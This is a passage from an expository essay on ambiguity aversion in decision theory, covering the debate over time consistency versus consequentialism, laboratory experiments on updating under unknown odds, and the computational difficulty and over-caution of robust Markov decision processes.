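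As evidence, they cite a 2007 experiment in which Yoram Halevy tested people's attitudes to ambiguity and whether they could reduce a lottery over lotteries, with all the odds known, to a single set of odds. Of the subjects who did this correctly, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of the others were averse to it. The correlation is striking, but it does not settle whether ambiguity aversion is an error. Some people may dislike not knowing which odds apply, even when another lottery with known odds determines them.

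Siniscalchi accepts the test but thinks that ambiguity aversion passes it. He argues that theorists should let people reconsider their preferences for as long as they like, and study only the preferences they keep. If someone still wants to choose $g$ today and $f$ after "not green", then in Siniscalchi's view a critic who finds this embarrassing is reporting their own taste. He also sees no useful difference between the smoker's craving and the inclination to switch to $f$, since both are ultimately processes in the brain. He doubts that the large majority of subjects, across several countries and age groups, are misapplying the same rule, and notes that some experiments try to control for this.

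Each side assumes what the other denies. Siniscalchi is right that refusing information involves no contradiction, but he starts with people whose preferences have survived reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein claim that few such people exist. An experimenter could test this by explaining the reversal to people and letting them choose again.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, questioned the proposed remedy. They argue that without information the choice of a prior is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. In the urn, a person whose prior has 20 blue balls prefers $f$ both before and after the message, and a person whose prior has 40 prefers $g$ both times. Both are consistent, and neither would refuse the message. But their choice between $f$ and $g$ depends on the prior, and nothing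 they know about the urn supports 20 over 40.

Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replied that many of the critics' arguments do not apply to several newer models of ambiguity aversion. He also thought that the critics undervalued what these models explain in economics. He considered Ellsberg's urns too narrow a test, because they are not the best setting for understanding why a reasonable person would want to allow for ambiguity.

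His first point holds for models that are time-consistent by construction, such as the smooth model that applies $\phi$ again at every step. If such a model also respects consequentialism, it avoids the problem with information, but it cannot produce Ellsberg's pair of choices, which started the debate, when the message about green is still to come.

In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accepted that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. They credited Truman Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. This does not commit them to sets of priors, and their original article had already called these questions important and objected to treating the answers as a matter of taste. But it does weaken the single prior's claim to be the standard, since consistency alone does not determine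 which prior a person should use.

### Advice to someone who will change their mind

Epstein and Ji accept ambiguity aversion but object to advising people to act strategically against their future selves. They raise the same objection to theories that produce inconsistent plans when the probabilities are known.

The objection applies to consistent planning only as advice, not as a description of what people do or as a way to cope with preferences they already have. It also requires a time-consistent alternative that is acceptable in other respects. Epstein and Ji's alternative is to paste the priors together, which in this urn means taking $f$. Siniscalchi's decision-maker refuses the message and holds $g$, and a person who cares about known odds could reasonably prefer that, even after paying a small fee for it.

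### Whether rectangular sets escape the problem

If the set of priors is rectangular for the message, a version of Good's theorem holds for maxmin. Let $v_k(j)$ be the worst-case value of option $j$ after message $E_k$. Because the minimum splits into nested minimums, the value of option $j$ today is the lowest average of these amounts. Then

$$\min_{P\in C}\sum_k P(E_k)\max_j v_k(j)\ \ge\ \max_j\ \min_{P\in C}\sum_k P(E_k)\,v_k(j).$$

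The left side is the value of hearing the message before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because, under every prior, the best option after each message is worth at least as much as any option chosen in advance. A time-consistent person may still decline information that has a cost, as in Epstein and Ji's model of sampling, but never declines free information that arrives on the schedule for which the set of priors is rectangular.

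Strict dilation is also impossible. The lowest probability of an event today is an average of its lowest probabilities after the messages, so it cannot be higher than all of them. But the hull rules out dilation by lowering today's value. In the example with two coins, the bet on a match is worth 20 from the start, so the person takes the sure 40 without looking at the fair coin.

The protection also depends on someone using the hull whether or not they accept the message. Suppose they use the hull if they accept the message about green, but the original set of priors if they decline it. They then compare $f$ at 1/2 with $g$ at 2/3, and would pay 1/6 to avoid the message, as before. To prevent this, they must value $g$ at 4/9 even when they decline. They then give up Ellsberg's choice of $g$ merely because the message was offered, although they could have held the bet without hearing it.

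The hull for one message also does not protect against another. Suppose someone uses the hull for the message about green, in which the number of red balls ranges from 18 to 50, and must choose between two bets. The first pays 1 unless the ball is green, and is worth 1/2. The second pays 1 on red and 0.3 on blue or green, and is worth $0.3+0.7\times0.2=0.44$, so they choose the first.

Suppose someone offers to tell them whether the ball is red. If it is, both bets pay 1. If it is not, the first becomes a bet on blue, which they value at 0.25, while the second pays 0.3 for certain, so they switch to the second. Getting the information therefore amounts to choosing the second bet, and they would pay up to 0.06 to avoid being told.

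An agent with a single prior never has a reason to refuse free information, whatever order the messages arrive in. The same is true of an agent who uses a relative-entropy penalty with one reference model, provided payoffs come at the end of the tree. However, neither approach allows Ellsberg's choices.

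## Which principle people break in experiments

To find out whether people who make Ellsberg's choices give up time consistency or consequentialism, an experimenter needs to have them choose before and after a message such as "not green", and to repeat the test with a different payoff for green. People violate time consistency if they change their choice after the message, and consequentialism if their choice after the message depends on what green would have paid.

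### Testing both principles on the same people

Dominiak and colleagues ran such a test in Mannheim in 2008 with 90 people. Their urn held 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in an unknown ratio, so yellow took the place of red. Participants chose between bets on yellow and blue, and between bets on "yellow or green" and "blue or green". They then made both choices again, supposing that the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid 4 euros.

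The analysis leaves out six people who reported no liking for an option they had chosen. Of the other 84 people, 46 made Ellsberg's choices. Of those who did, 35 satisfied only consequentialism, six satisfied only time consistency and five satisfied neither.

The design makes consequentialism easier to satisfy than time consistency. Whatever a person chose at the start, only one of the four possible pairs of later choices is time-consistent, while two satisfy consequentialism. Random choice would therefore satisfy time consistency 25 per cent of the time and consequentialism 50 per cent. Among people who were not neutral to ambiguity, the actual rates were 12 and 79 per cent, so the design does not fully explain the difference.

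The way the later bets paid out is a more serious problem. If a green ball came up, the experimenters kept drawing until they got another colour. Green therefore never paid anything, and "yellow or green" paid exactly when "yellow" did. Anyone who noticed this had good reason to satisfy consequentialism, even if they agreed with Machina, because his argument is about risks that a person has actually borne.

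Bleichrodt and colleagues gave people a real message instead. In Rotterdam in 2018, 157 participants first bet on the colour of a card from a bag of 100, of which 33 were red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown ratio. A second bag held 200 cards, half odd-numbered and half even-numbered. Each half had 33 red cards and the same unknown split of the other 67. Participants named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. They then learned whether it was odd or even and chose a colour again. The prize was 10 euros, and each participant was paid for one decision, determined by a sealed envelope they had drawn at the start.

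Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, however the other cards split between blue and yellow. Betting on red for both wins on only 66. But once the person learns whether the card is odd or even, the first bet is no longer hedged and only red has known odds. This is a case of dilation, because the first bet becomes ambiguous whichever answer the person learns.

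Time consistency requires people to keep the colour they planned. Consequentialism requires them to choose as they did with the first bag, which had no lost branch. This comparison assumes that people thought of the two bags the same way, although different participants had set their contents.

| Ambiguity-averse participants | Dominiak and colleagues | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 46 | 51 |
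| Satisfied consequentialism | 76% | 74% |
| Satisfied time consistency | 13% | 53% |
| Satisfied time consistency, not counting those who planned red for both | – | 18% |

Of the ambiguity-averse people in Rotterdam, 22 planned a hedge. After the message, 17 of them switched to red and four kept to the plan.

Some of the violations are probably noise. Among the 66 people who were neutral to ambiguity, 21 per cent violated time consistency and 21 per cent violated consequentialism. The rates for ambiguity-averse people were 47 and 26 per cent. Ambiguity-averse people therefore violated time consistency much more often than neutral people did, but violated consequentialism hardly more often.

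### The people who look consistent

The last row of the table leaves out people who, according to Bleichrodt and colleagues, made a mistake. In the whole sample, 43 participants planned red for both odd and even cards, although the hedge wins on one more card. Their choice had an expected loss of only 5 cents, and Bleichrodt and colleagues think these participants took a mental shortcut to avoid ambiguity.

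But under Epstein and Schneider's theory, someone who expected the message would also plan red. A rectangular set allows few blue cards among the odd ones together with few yellow cards among the even ones, so the hedge looks worse than red. Of the 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 18 planned red for both and satisfied both principles, while 17 planned a hedge and then switched to red.

The shortcut is still the more likely explanation, because when participants made their plans, they did not know that they would hear a message and choose again. In the Mannheim experiment, people who follow Epstein and Schneider's model would be even harder to identify. Someone who used the rectangular hull of the urn's priors would choose yellow over blue and "yellow or green" over "blue or green", both before and after the message. Dominiak and colleagues would classify this person as neutral to ambiguity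 and consistent with expected utility. Their experiment is good evidence about people who make Ellsberg's choices, but it cannot show how many people avoid those choices by working backward.

### Do people foresee that they will switch?

The Rotterdam experiment could not separate people who fail to foresee a switch from those who would plan around it, because the message came as a surprise. Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, studied this difference with a Bingo Blower, a transparent machine that keeps coloured balls moving. The 58 participants could see all three colours but could not count the 4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow balls.

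In each of 60 problems, participants divided tokens among the three colours, knowing that a hint would follow. If the hint was "not blue", they lost the tokens on blue and could redistribute the rest between red and yellow. One problem counted for payment. Nobody saw the result of a draw until the end, so participants could not learn the mix of colours from past results.

Georgalos fitted four types to each person's choices:

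- an expected-utility maximiser who uses Bayes' rule;
- a naive planner, who does not foresee the switch;
- a resolute planner, who keeps to the original plan and so gives up consequentialism;
- a sophisticated planner, who follows Siniscalchi's consistent planning.

Expected utility described about half of the participants. Most of the others were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. This supports Siniscalchi's theory as a description of people who depart from expected utility. It also counts against the idea that they keep their plans by updating as Hanany and Klibanoff propose.

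Caferra, Hey and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*. They replaced the blower with an "Ambiguity Box", an animation of squares in two colours, and gave 35 two-stage problems to students in Bari. They paid one group of 58 for a randomly chosen problem, while another 58 made hypothetical choices.

| Best-fitting type | Paid group | Unpaid group |
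|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 57% | 67% |
| Resolute | 36% | 24% |
| Myopic | 5% | 9% |
| Sophisticated | 2% | 0% |

The myopic type treats each stage as if it were the last, and so shows even less foresight than the naive planner. Caferra and colleagues conclude that most people are dynamically consistent and that payment makes ambiguity more salient.

Their estimates do not support such a strong conclusion. In the fitted models, the range of probabilities a person considers never extends more than 5 per cent either side of the true value, so a true probability of 0.50 becomes a range of at most 0.475 to 0.525. With so little ambiguity, sophisticated planning is almost the same as expected utility, and the method of comparison favours expected utility because it has fewer parameters.

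Resolute planning should also be almost the same as expected utility, but the two models often fit very differently. For one paid participant, the resolute model has a range of only 1 per cent and a log-likelihood of −104, compared with −156 for expected utility. Something other than ambiguity must explain most of that difference, so the share of resolute planners is weak evidence that people give up consequentialism. The study by Georgalos is more informative on this point, although it also infers how people plan from a fitted model instead of asking them.

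### How people use new information

People who drop time consistency still need a way to update. Among the 35 ambiguity-averse people in Mannheim who satisfied only consequentialism, 83 per cent chose as prior-by-prior updating predicts, and the other 17 per cent as maximum-likelihood updating predicts. In *Learning under ambiguity: An experiment in gradual information processing*, Ngangoué (2021) asked people for buying and selling prices for an asset with unknown odds, and 54 per cent gave prices that fitted prior-by-prior updating. Prior-by-prior updating is therefore the most common of these rules, but many people don't follow it.

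Both rules assume that people can tell what an observation is evidence for. Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, found that many cannot. In their first experiment, while blindfolded, 99 students in Tilburg each filled a bag with chips from a box of 50 red and 50 black. They could win 10 euros by betting on the colour of a chip drawn from this bag or from one that held equal numbers of each colour. For a single bet, 23 per cent chose the bag they had filled.

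Other students had to bet twice on the same bag, with the first chip put back before the second draw. This should make the unknown bag more attractive, because the first chip is a clue to its contents. With ten chips in the bag, betting on the colour just drawn wins 54.5 per cent of the time. With four chips, the clue raises the expected winnings over both bets from 10 euros to 11.20. Still, only 39 per cent chose the unknown bag when it held ten chips, and 29 per cent when it held four.

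A person who strongly dislikes unknown odds might knowingly give up the extra money. But of the 23 people who chose the unknown bag for two bets, nine bet against the evidence the second time. Ambiguity aversion explains this poorly, since they had filled the bag at random from an evenly mixed box. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a colour is less likely to come up again because it has just appeared, is a better explanation.

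Making the evidence more obvious helped only a little:

- In a second experiment, 47 people had to draw a sample chip before choosing a bag. Of the 35 who correctly said that its colour was now more likely to be in the majority, 23 still chose the bag with known odds.
- In a third, 43 people named the lowest prize they would accept for a bet made after seeing a draw, when the alternative was a 20-euro prize without one. For someone who only cares about expected winnings, the answer is 16.20 euros. Fifteen people named less than 14 euros, which overvalues the draw, and eight of these then planned to ignore it or bet against it.
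- In a fourth, the first draw revealed the unknown bag's contents completely, and 75 per cent of 32 people chose that bag. When they then faced the four-chip task, only 31 per cent chose the unknown bag.

In Trautmann and Zeckhauser's experiments, which did not test time consistency, people passed up information that would have helped them, and many did not know how to use it when they had it. This complicates the debate about free information, because avoiding information in a laboratory does not by itself show that someone is planning around a later change of mind, as Siniscalchi's decision-maker does.

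Information may also change how much people dislike ambiguity. *Learning under ambiguity: An experimental investigation* (2025) varied how many draws people saw before choosing, and measured their beliefs separately from the known odds they considered as good as the ambiguous bet. Seeing draws made people more neutral toward ambiguity. In small samples, this shift affected their preferences about as much as their departures from Bayes' rule did. Most of the disputed theories keep the attitude fixed and let only beliefs change, so an experimenter who relies on them may mistake a change in attitude for an unusual way of updating.

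### How many people need more than one prior

All of this matters less if a single prior can account for most behaviour. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) examined 50 investment choices by each of 154 people. For each choice, participants divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid off in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the probabilities of the other two were unknown. One of the 50 choices, picked at random, determined the payment.

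Dembo and colleagues gave each person a score for how closely a model fits their choices. A score of 0.9 means the choices fit the model if we allow the person to waste up to a tenth of the budget. The test does not assume any particular utility function.

| Model | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Any consistent ranking based on equal probabilities | 44.8% |
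| Extra weight on the worse or the better of the two unknown states | 39.6% |
| Better of the previous two models for each person | 50.0% |
| Any consistent ranking that respects the known odds and treats the unknown states alike | 68.2% |

At this standard, a single prior is enough to fit the choices of about 45 per cent of people, though many of them do not maximise expected utility. Another 23 per cent fit only if the probabilities may vary from choice to choice, and the remaining 32 per cent fit none of the models. Allowing single priors with unequal probabilities makes little difference.

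The 23 per cent is an upper limit on the share of people whose choices require a theory of ambiguity aversion, because the last model is very permissive and also allows ambiguity seeking. The model in the third row includes maxmin, and its best-fitting weights suggest only mild ambiguity aversion on average. Dembo and colleagues also compared these people with 168 others who made the same kind of choices with all the probabilities known. Expected utility fitted the two groups about equally well, which means that many departures from it have nothing to do with ambiguity.

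These choices involved no messages, so they do not show how people update. They suggest that the conflict between time consistency and consequentialism affects a minority of people, at least in simple investment problems. This fits the Rotterdam results, where a third of participants were averse to ambiguity, better than the Mannheim results, where more than half were. Bleichrodt and colleagues made ambiguity aversion slightly costly, which may explain part of that difference.

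### From what people do to what they should do

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that a realistic model of ambiguity aversion should give up time consistency, and they limit this conclusion to describing how people behave. They noted in an earlier version that people who violate time consistency value ways of binding themselves to a plan more than people who violate consequentialism do. An economist who wants to predict demand for such commitments has good reason to start from these results, although the mistakes in the experiments cost people only a few cents.

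The results are much weaker evidence about rational choice. More than a quarter of the participants in Rotterdam passed over a bet with better known odds, and many in Tilburg bet against the evidence. Few people would say that being common makes either choice rational, and the same is true of switching after a message.

Experiments can test some of the factual claims on which arguments about rationality depend. For example, Siniscalchi and his critics disagree about whether ambiguity aversion survives reflection. But none of these experimenters showed people their own reversals and let them choose again.

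The closest evidence comes from Mannheim, where participants rated how strongly they liked each choice. People who satisfied both principles lost less confidence when they moved on to the questions about the message than people who violated either. Those who switched may have sensed that something was wrong, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein would expect, but they may also have found the later bets harder to judge because the odds were no longer known.

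## Computation and excess caution in robust sequential control

Time consistency makes it much easier for an engineer to produce a plan for a robot or a stock-control system, because the engineer can work backward one step at a time. But the resulting plan may guard against models that the engineer knows to be impossible.

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in one of finitely many states $s$, and the controller picks an action $a$. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability $p(s')$ that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and the controller receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A policy specifies the action for each situation. The controller wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\beta^t$.

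Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied the case of unknown probabilities in 1973. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, gave it the form that most later work uses. For each state and action, Nature picks the transition probabilities from a set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, and the value $v(s)$ of being in state $s$ solves the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\beta v(s')\big].$$

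Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Nature may shift up to 0.1 of probability between them. Moving 0.1 from the best state to the worst lowers the mean the most, from 6.8 to 5.8. The minimum has a similarly simple form for many ambiguity sets, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that solving the robust problem then takes no more work than solving the ordinary one.

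To solve the equation, a programmer starts with any guess for $v$, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the results differ by at most $\beta d$. With $\beta=0.9$, 44 rounds therefore reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its original size.

For less convenient sets, each round can take too long in practice. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addresses this by adapting a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy through many small changes to its action probabilities.

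### Why the worst case splits by state

Once the controller's policy is fixed, finding the worst model is itself a decision process, in which the actions are the allowed transition probabilities and the reward is the controller's loss. In an ordinary decision process, the action chosen in one state doesn't restrict the actions available in another. Rectangularity ensures that the same holds for the choice of transition probabilities, so one can find the worst model state by state, just as one would find the best policy.

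If the sets are also closed and convex, a single policy that does not depend on the past is optimal from every starting state. Julien Grand-Clément shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the best guarantee is then the same whether Nature chooses a model once or chooses a new one at every step.

Without rectangularity, even calculating a given policy's worst-case performance can be hard. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that this problem is NP-hard in general, and *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that it remains hard even when the ambiguity sets are convex. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and such a method would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

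Grand-Clément bases a proof on the problem of deciding whether $n$ towns joined by one-way roads have a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

1. Let a system move from town to town along the roads, with a reward of 1 for each visit to the home town. The controller has no decisions to make.
2. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. For every town, the probabilities on the roads leading into it must add up to one. This condition links her choices in different towns.
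3. Under this condition, the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps. Discounting makes irregular returns worth more than regular ones with the same average, so Nature does best if the system returns exactly every $n$ steps. The total reward is then $1/(1-\beta^n)$.
4. She can arrange this only if the round trip exists, so anyone who could calculate the worst case could solve the puzzle.

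With ten towns and $\beta=0.9$, the total in step 3 is about 1.54. Without the condition on incoming roads, Nature can choose the roads out of each town separately. This makes the calculation easy, but the total may fall to 1, because Nature may be able to send the system away from home for good.

This difficulty can arise without ambiguity aversion. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the average reward across just two fixed models with known weights is also intractable in general. In both cases, one unknown affects many steps.

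### A fixed coin and a changing one

A coin with a fixed bias is the simplest example of such an unknown. Suppose its probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet pays 1 if two tosses differ. This is the earlier bet on the two-step random walk, with a prize of 1 instead of 100. Its worst-case value is 0.48 if the bias is fixed. The robust Bellman equation without discounting gives only 0.40, because Nature can choose a new bias after seeing the first toss.

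Grand-Clément also considers the case where Nature can change the probabilities but must choose them before observing the current state. For the coin, Nature sets the bias of the second toss without knowing the result of the first. The table gives the lowest expected payoff in each case.

| Payoff from two tosses | One fixed bias | Bias may change, first toss unseen | Bias may change, first toss seen |
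|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each head | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 if the tosses differ | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 1 if the tosses match | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

For the bet that the tosses differ, letting the bias change between tosses does not by itself lower the worst-case value. The value falls only when the bias can respond to the first toss, which an ordinary coin's bias cannot do. Hiding the first toss from Nature prevents this, but it makes the calculation harder because Nature must then plan using beliefs about the current state.

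If the bias is fixed, 0.40 is still a valid guarantee, since the larger set of models includes every fixed coin. Similarly, if a set built from data contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability the robust policy's expected reward is no lower than its calculated worst case.

The guarantee is too low. A controller who can exchange the bet for a sure 0.45 will do so, and will lose at least 0.03 on average whatever the bias. The relative gap can also grow with the length of the plan. The lowest probability that ten tosses alternate throughout is about 0.0016 with a fixed bias, but only about a sixth of that, 0.00026, if Nature can respond to each toss.

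The value of 0.48 assumes that the controller keeps the bet. A controller that updates prior by prior will make the exchange after the first toss if it can, because the bet's worst-case value falls to 0.40 after either result. A programmer can often prevent this by fixing the policy in advance, so for machines, ease of computation is often a better reason to use a rectangular set than avoiding a reversal.

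Planning for a changing world can also remove the benefit of learning. In an example of Grand-Clément's, which we can describe with two buttons, one button leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The controller presses a button at every second step. With $\beta=0.9$:

- If the same button always works, the controller can press one at random, see what happens and then win every time. The guaranteed total is about 4.29.
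- If Nature can swap the buttons between presses, past results are useless. The best policy is to keep choosing at random, which guarantees about 2.37.

The guarantee is also 2.37 if the buttons never change but Nature can choose any probability $p$ that the first one works, with $1-p$ for the second. Nature then sets $p$ to one half, and there is nothing to learn. Maxmin has the same problem with signals that might be pure noise.

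### Static and game formulations

In a static formulation, Nature commits to one model, while in a game formulation it can respond as the process unfolds. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares the two formulations for a controller that must also keep a second total, called utility, above a minimum. The policy tracks how much utility the controller still has to collect.

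In the paper's example, two routes lead to the same state but leave different amounts to collect. A static Nature must give the next move the same probabilities after both routes. A Nature that responds to the route can make one outcome more likely after the first route and less likely after the second, which lowers the policy's worst-case utility enough to violate its constraint. The two formulations agree for policies that depend only on the original state. The coin example works the same way, since the state does not record the first toss but the payoff depends on it.

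The static formulation better represents a true model that stays fixed, but it can be hard to solve even with two possible models. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves this for policies that do not randomise. In its construction, each round has a cost, and the controller chooses which of the two models will impose it. Suppose the costs are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The controller can assign both 3s to one model and the three 2s to the other, so the total is 6 under each model. In general, deciding whether a list of costs can be divided equally is NP-hard.

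If Nature can switch models every round, the same policy has a cost of 12. A controller who randomises evenly in each round has an expected cost of 6 in either formulation, without searching for a division. But randomising does not make every static problem easy. The paper also constructs a case in which a randomised policy is better than all similar policies but not the best overall, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck there.

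Unknown rewards can also link the steps. Grand-Clément shows that linear programming solves the problem when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. But *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard when the transition probabilities have a rectangular uncertainty set and the costs follow one unknown function from a finite list throughout. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is NP-hard even if the policy only has to come within 0.36 of the best worst-case cost.

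### Less cautious sets

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem relaxed rectangularity across actions. In their version, Nature still chooses separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other, and Nature must choose before seeing the action.

Suppose one action succeeds with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If we take the worst $p$ separately for each action, both have a success rate of 0.2. But if the same $p$ applies to both, a controller who picks between them with equal probability succeeds half the time, whatever $p$ is.

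The higher guarantee depends on randomising, which may be hard to explain to a patient whose treatment it decides. Randomising also does not help with the coin bet, where the controller has no actions to randomise over and the link is between states.

In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément model links between states by describing the transition probabilities for each state and action as a mixture, with known weights, of a few unknown distributions called factors. Nature chooses each factor once, and that choice applies wherever the factor appears. For example, the same unknown distribution of customer demand could affect a shop at every level of stock.

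This model is easy to solve if the reward does not depend on the next state. Nature then chooses each factor to minimize its average future value. The same choice is worst for every state and action, so nature would gain nothing by choosing separately for each. Grand-Clément proves that the worst-case value is the same as under the rectangular hull, a larger set, and suggests that it may be easier to use the hull directly. Shared factors can reduce the number of quantities to estimate, but they do not make the plan any less cautious than using the hull would.

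If the reward depends on the next state, the problem is NP-hard even with one factor. The proof, which Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding, uses a network of people. At each step, the system draws a person from the same unknown distribution, and the controller earns 1 unless that person knows the person drawn in the previous step.

Nature's best strategy is to draw uniformly from the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If this group has $k$ members, the controller then earns the reward only if the same person is drawn twice in a row, which has probability $1/k$. Computing the worst case would therefore give the size of the largest such group, which is NP-hard to find. If Nature could choose separately after each draw, it would always pick someone the last person knows, and the controller would earn nothing. The coin bet has the same structure, with two sides instead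 of many people, but its worst case is easy to find because only one number is unknown.

Another approach limits how often Nature can depart from the estimated model. Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu call this "lightning does not strike twice". Suppose a machine has an estimated 99 per cent chance of getting through each period without a fault, and Nature can lower that chance to 90 per cent. The table shows the chance of ten periods without a fault.

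| Periods in which Nature may depart from the estimate | Worst-case chance of no faults |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| At most two | 0.75 |
| All ten | 0.35 |

A programmer can solve this version by adding the number of past departures to the state. In 2016 Mannor, Mebel and Xu extended the idea to k-rectangular sets, for which the past leaves at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for the remaining states. The enlarged problem has at most $k$ times as many states.

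This method requires the controller to observe the probabilities Nature used as well as the outcomes. The machine's operator would have to know that the chance of a fault had risen in a period even if no fault occurred. The method also suits occasional disturbances better than a fixed but unknown probability. If the estimate assumes a fair coin and the true probability of heads is 0.6, the true probability differs from the estimate on every toss.

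Some non-rectangular sets may be manageable without such information. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies sets defined by a single limit on the total error across all states. It shows that the general hardness result does not apply to these sets and gives the first algorithms for evaluating policies under them. In experiments, these algorithms did much better than brute-force search. This is promising for systems whose errors are unlikely to be large in every state at once, although evaluating a policy is only part of finding the best one.

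### Rewards over the long run

Discounting suits many financial problems, but the operator of a communications network may care about average performance over a very long period. The worst case can then depend on tiny differences in the set of models. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives the example of a system that receives no reward until it reaches a state where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the system has probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching that state at each step, its long-run average reward is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ and 0 if $\varepsilon$ is zero.

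With discounting, the value changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$. For $\beta=0.99$, it is about 50 per cent of the maximum when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 9 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Without discounting, the value depends entirely on whether the set includes exactly zero, which no finite amount of data can settle.

Earlier robust Bellman equations for long-run averages covered cases in which the best average is the same from every starting state. Wang and Atia allow it to differ. They write $g(s)$ for the long-run average from state $s$ and $h(s)$ for the temporary advantage or disadvantage of starting there. The first of their two equations concerns only the averages:

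$$g(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,g(s').$$

The second considers only the actions and probabilities that are optimal in the first, and chooses among them by current reward and temporary advantage:

$$g(s)+h(s)=\max_a\min_p\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,h(s')\Big\}.$$

The order matters because even a small difference in the long-run average eventually outweighs any temporary gain. Every finite solution gives the correct averages and a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, even against a Nature that responds to the whole history. Some problems have no finite solution, although an optimal policy still exists. When a finite solution exists, Wang and Atia's algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies, but its estimates of the averages can converge very slowly.

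The ambiguity sets are rectangular across both states and actions, so this approach is also too cautious when the true model is fixed. The loss can be large over a long run. In the two-button example, a controller who learns which button works will win on almost every press, while one who guards against the buttons being swapped will win on only half.
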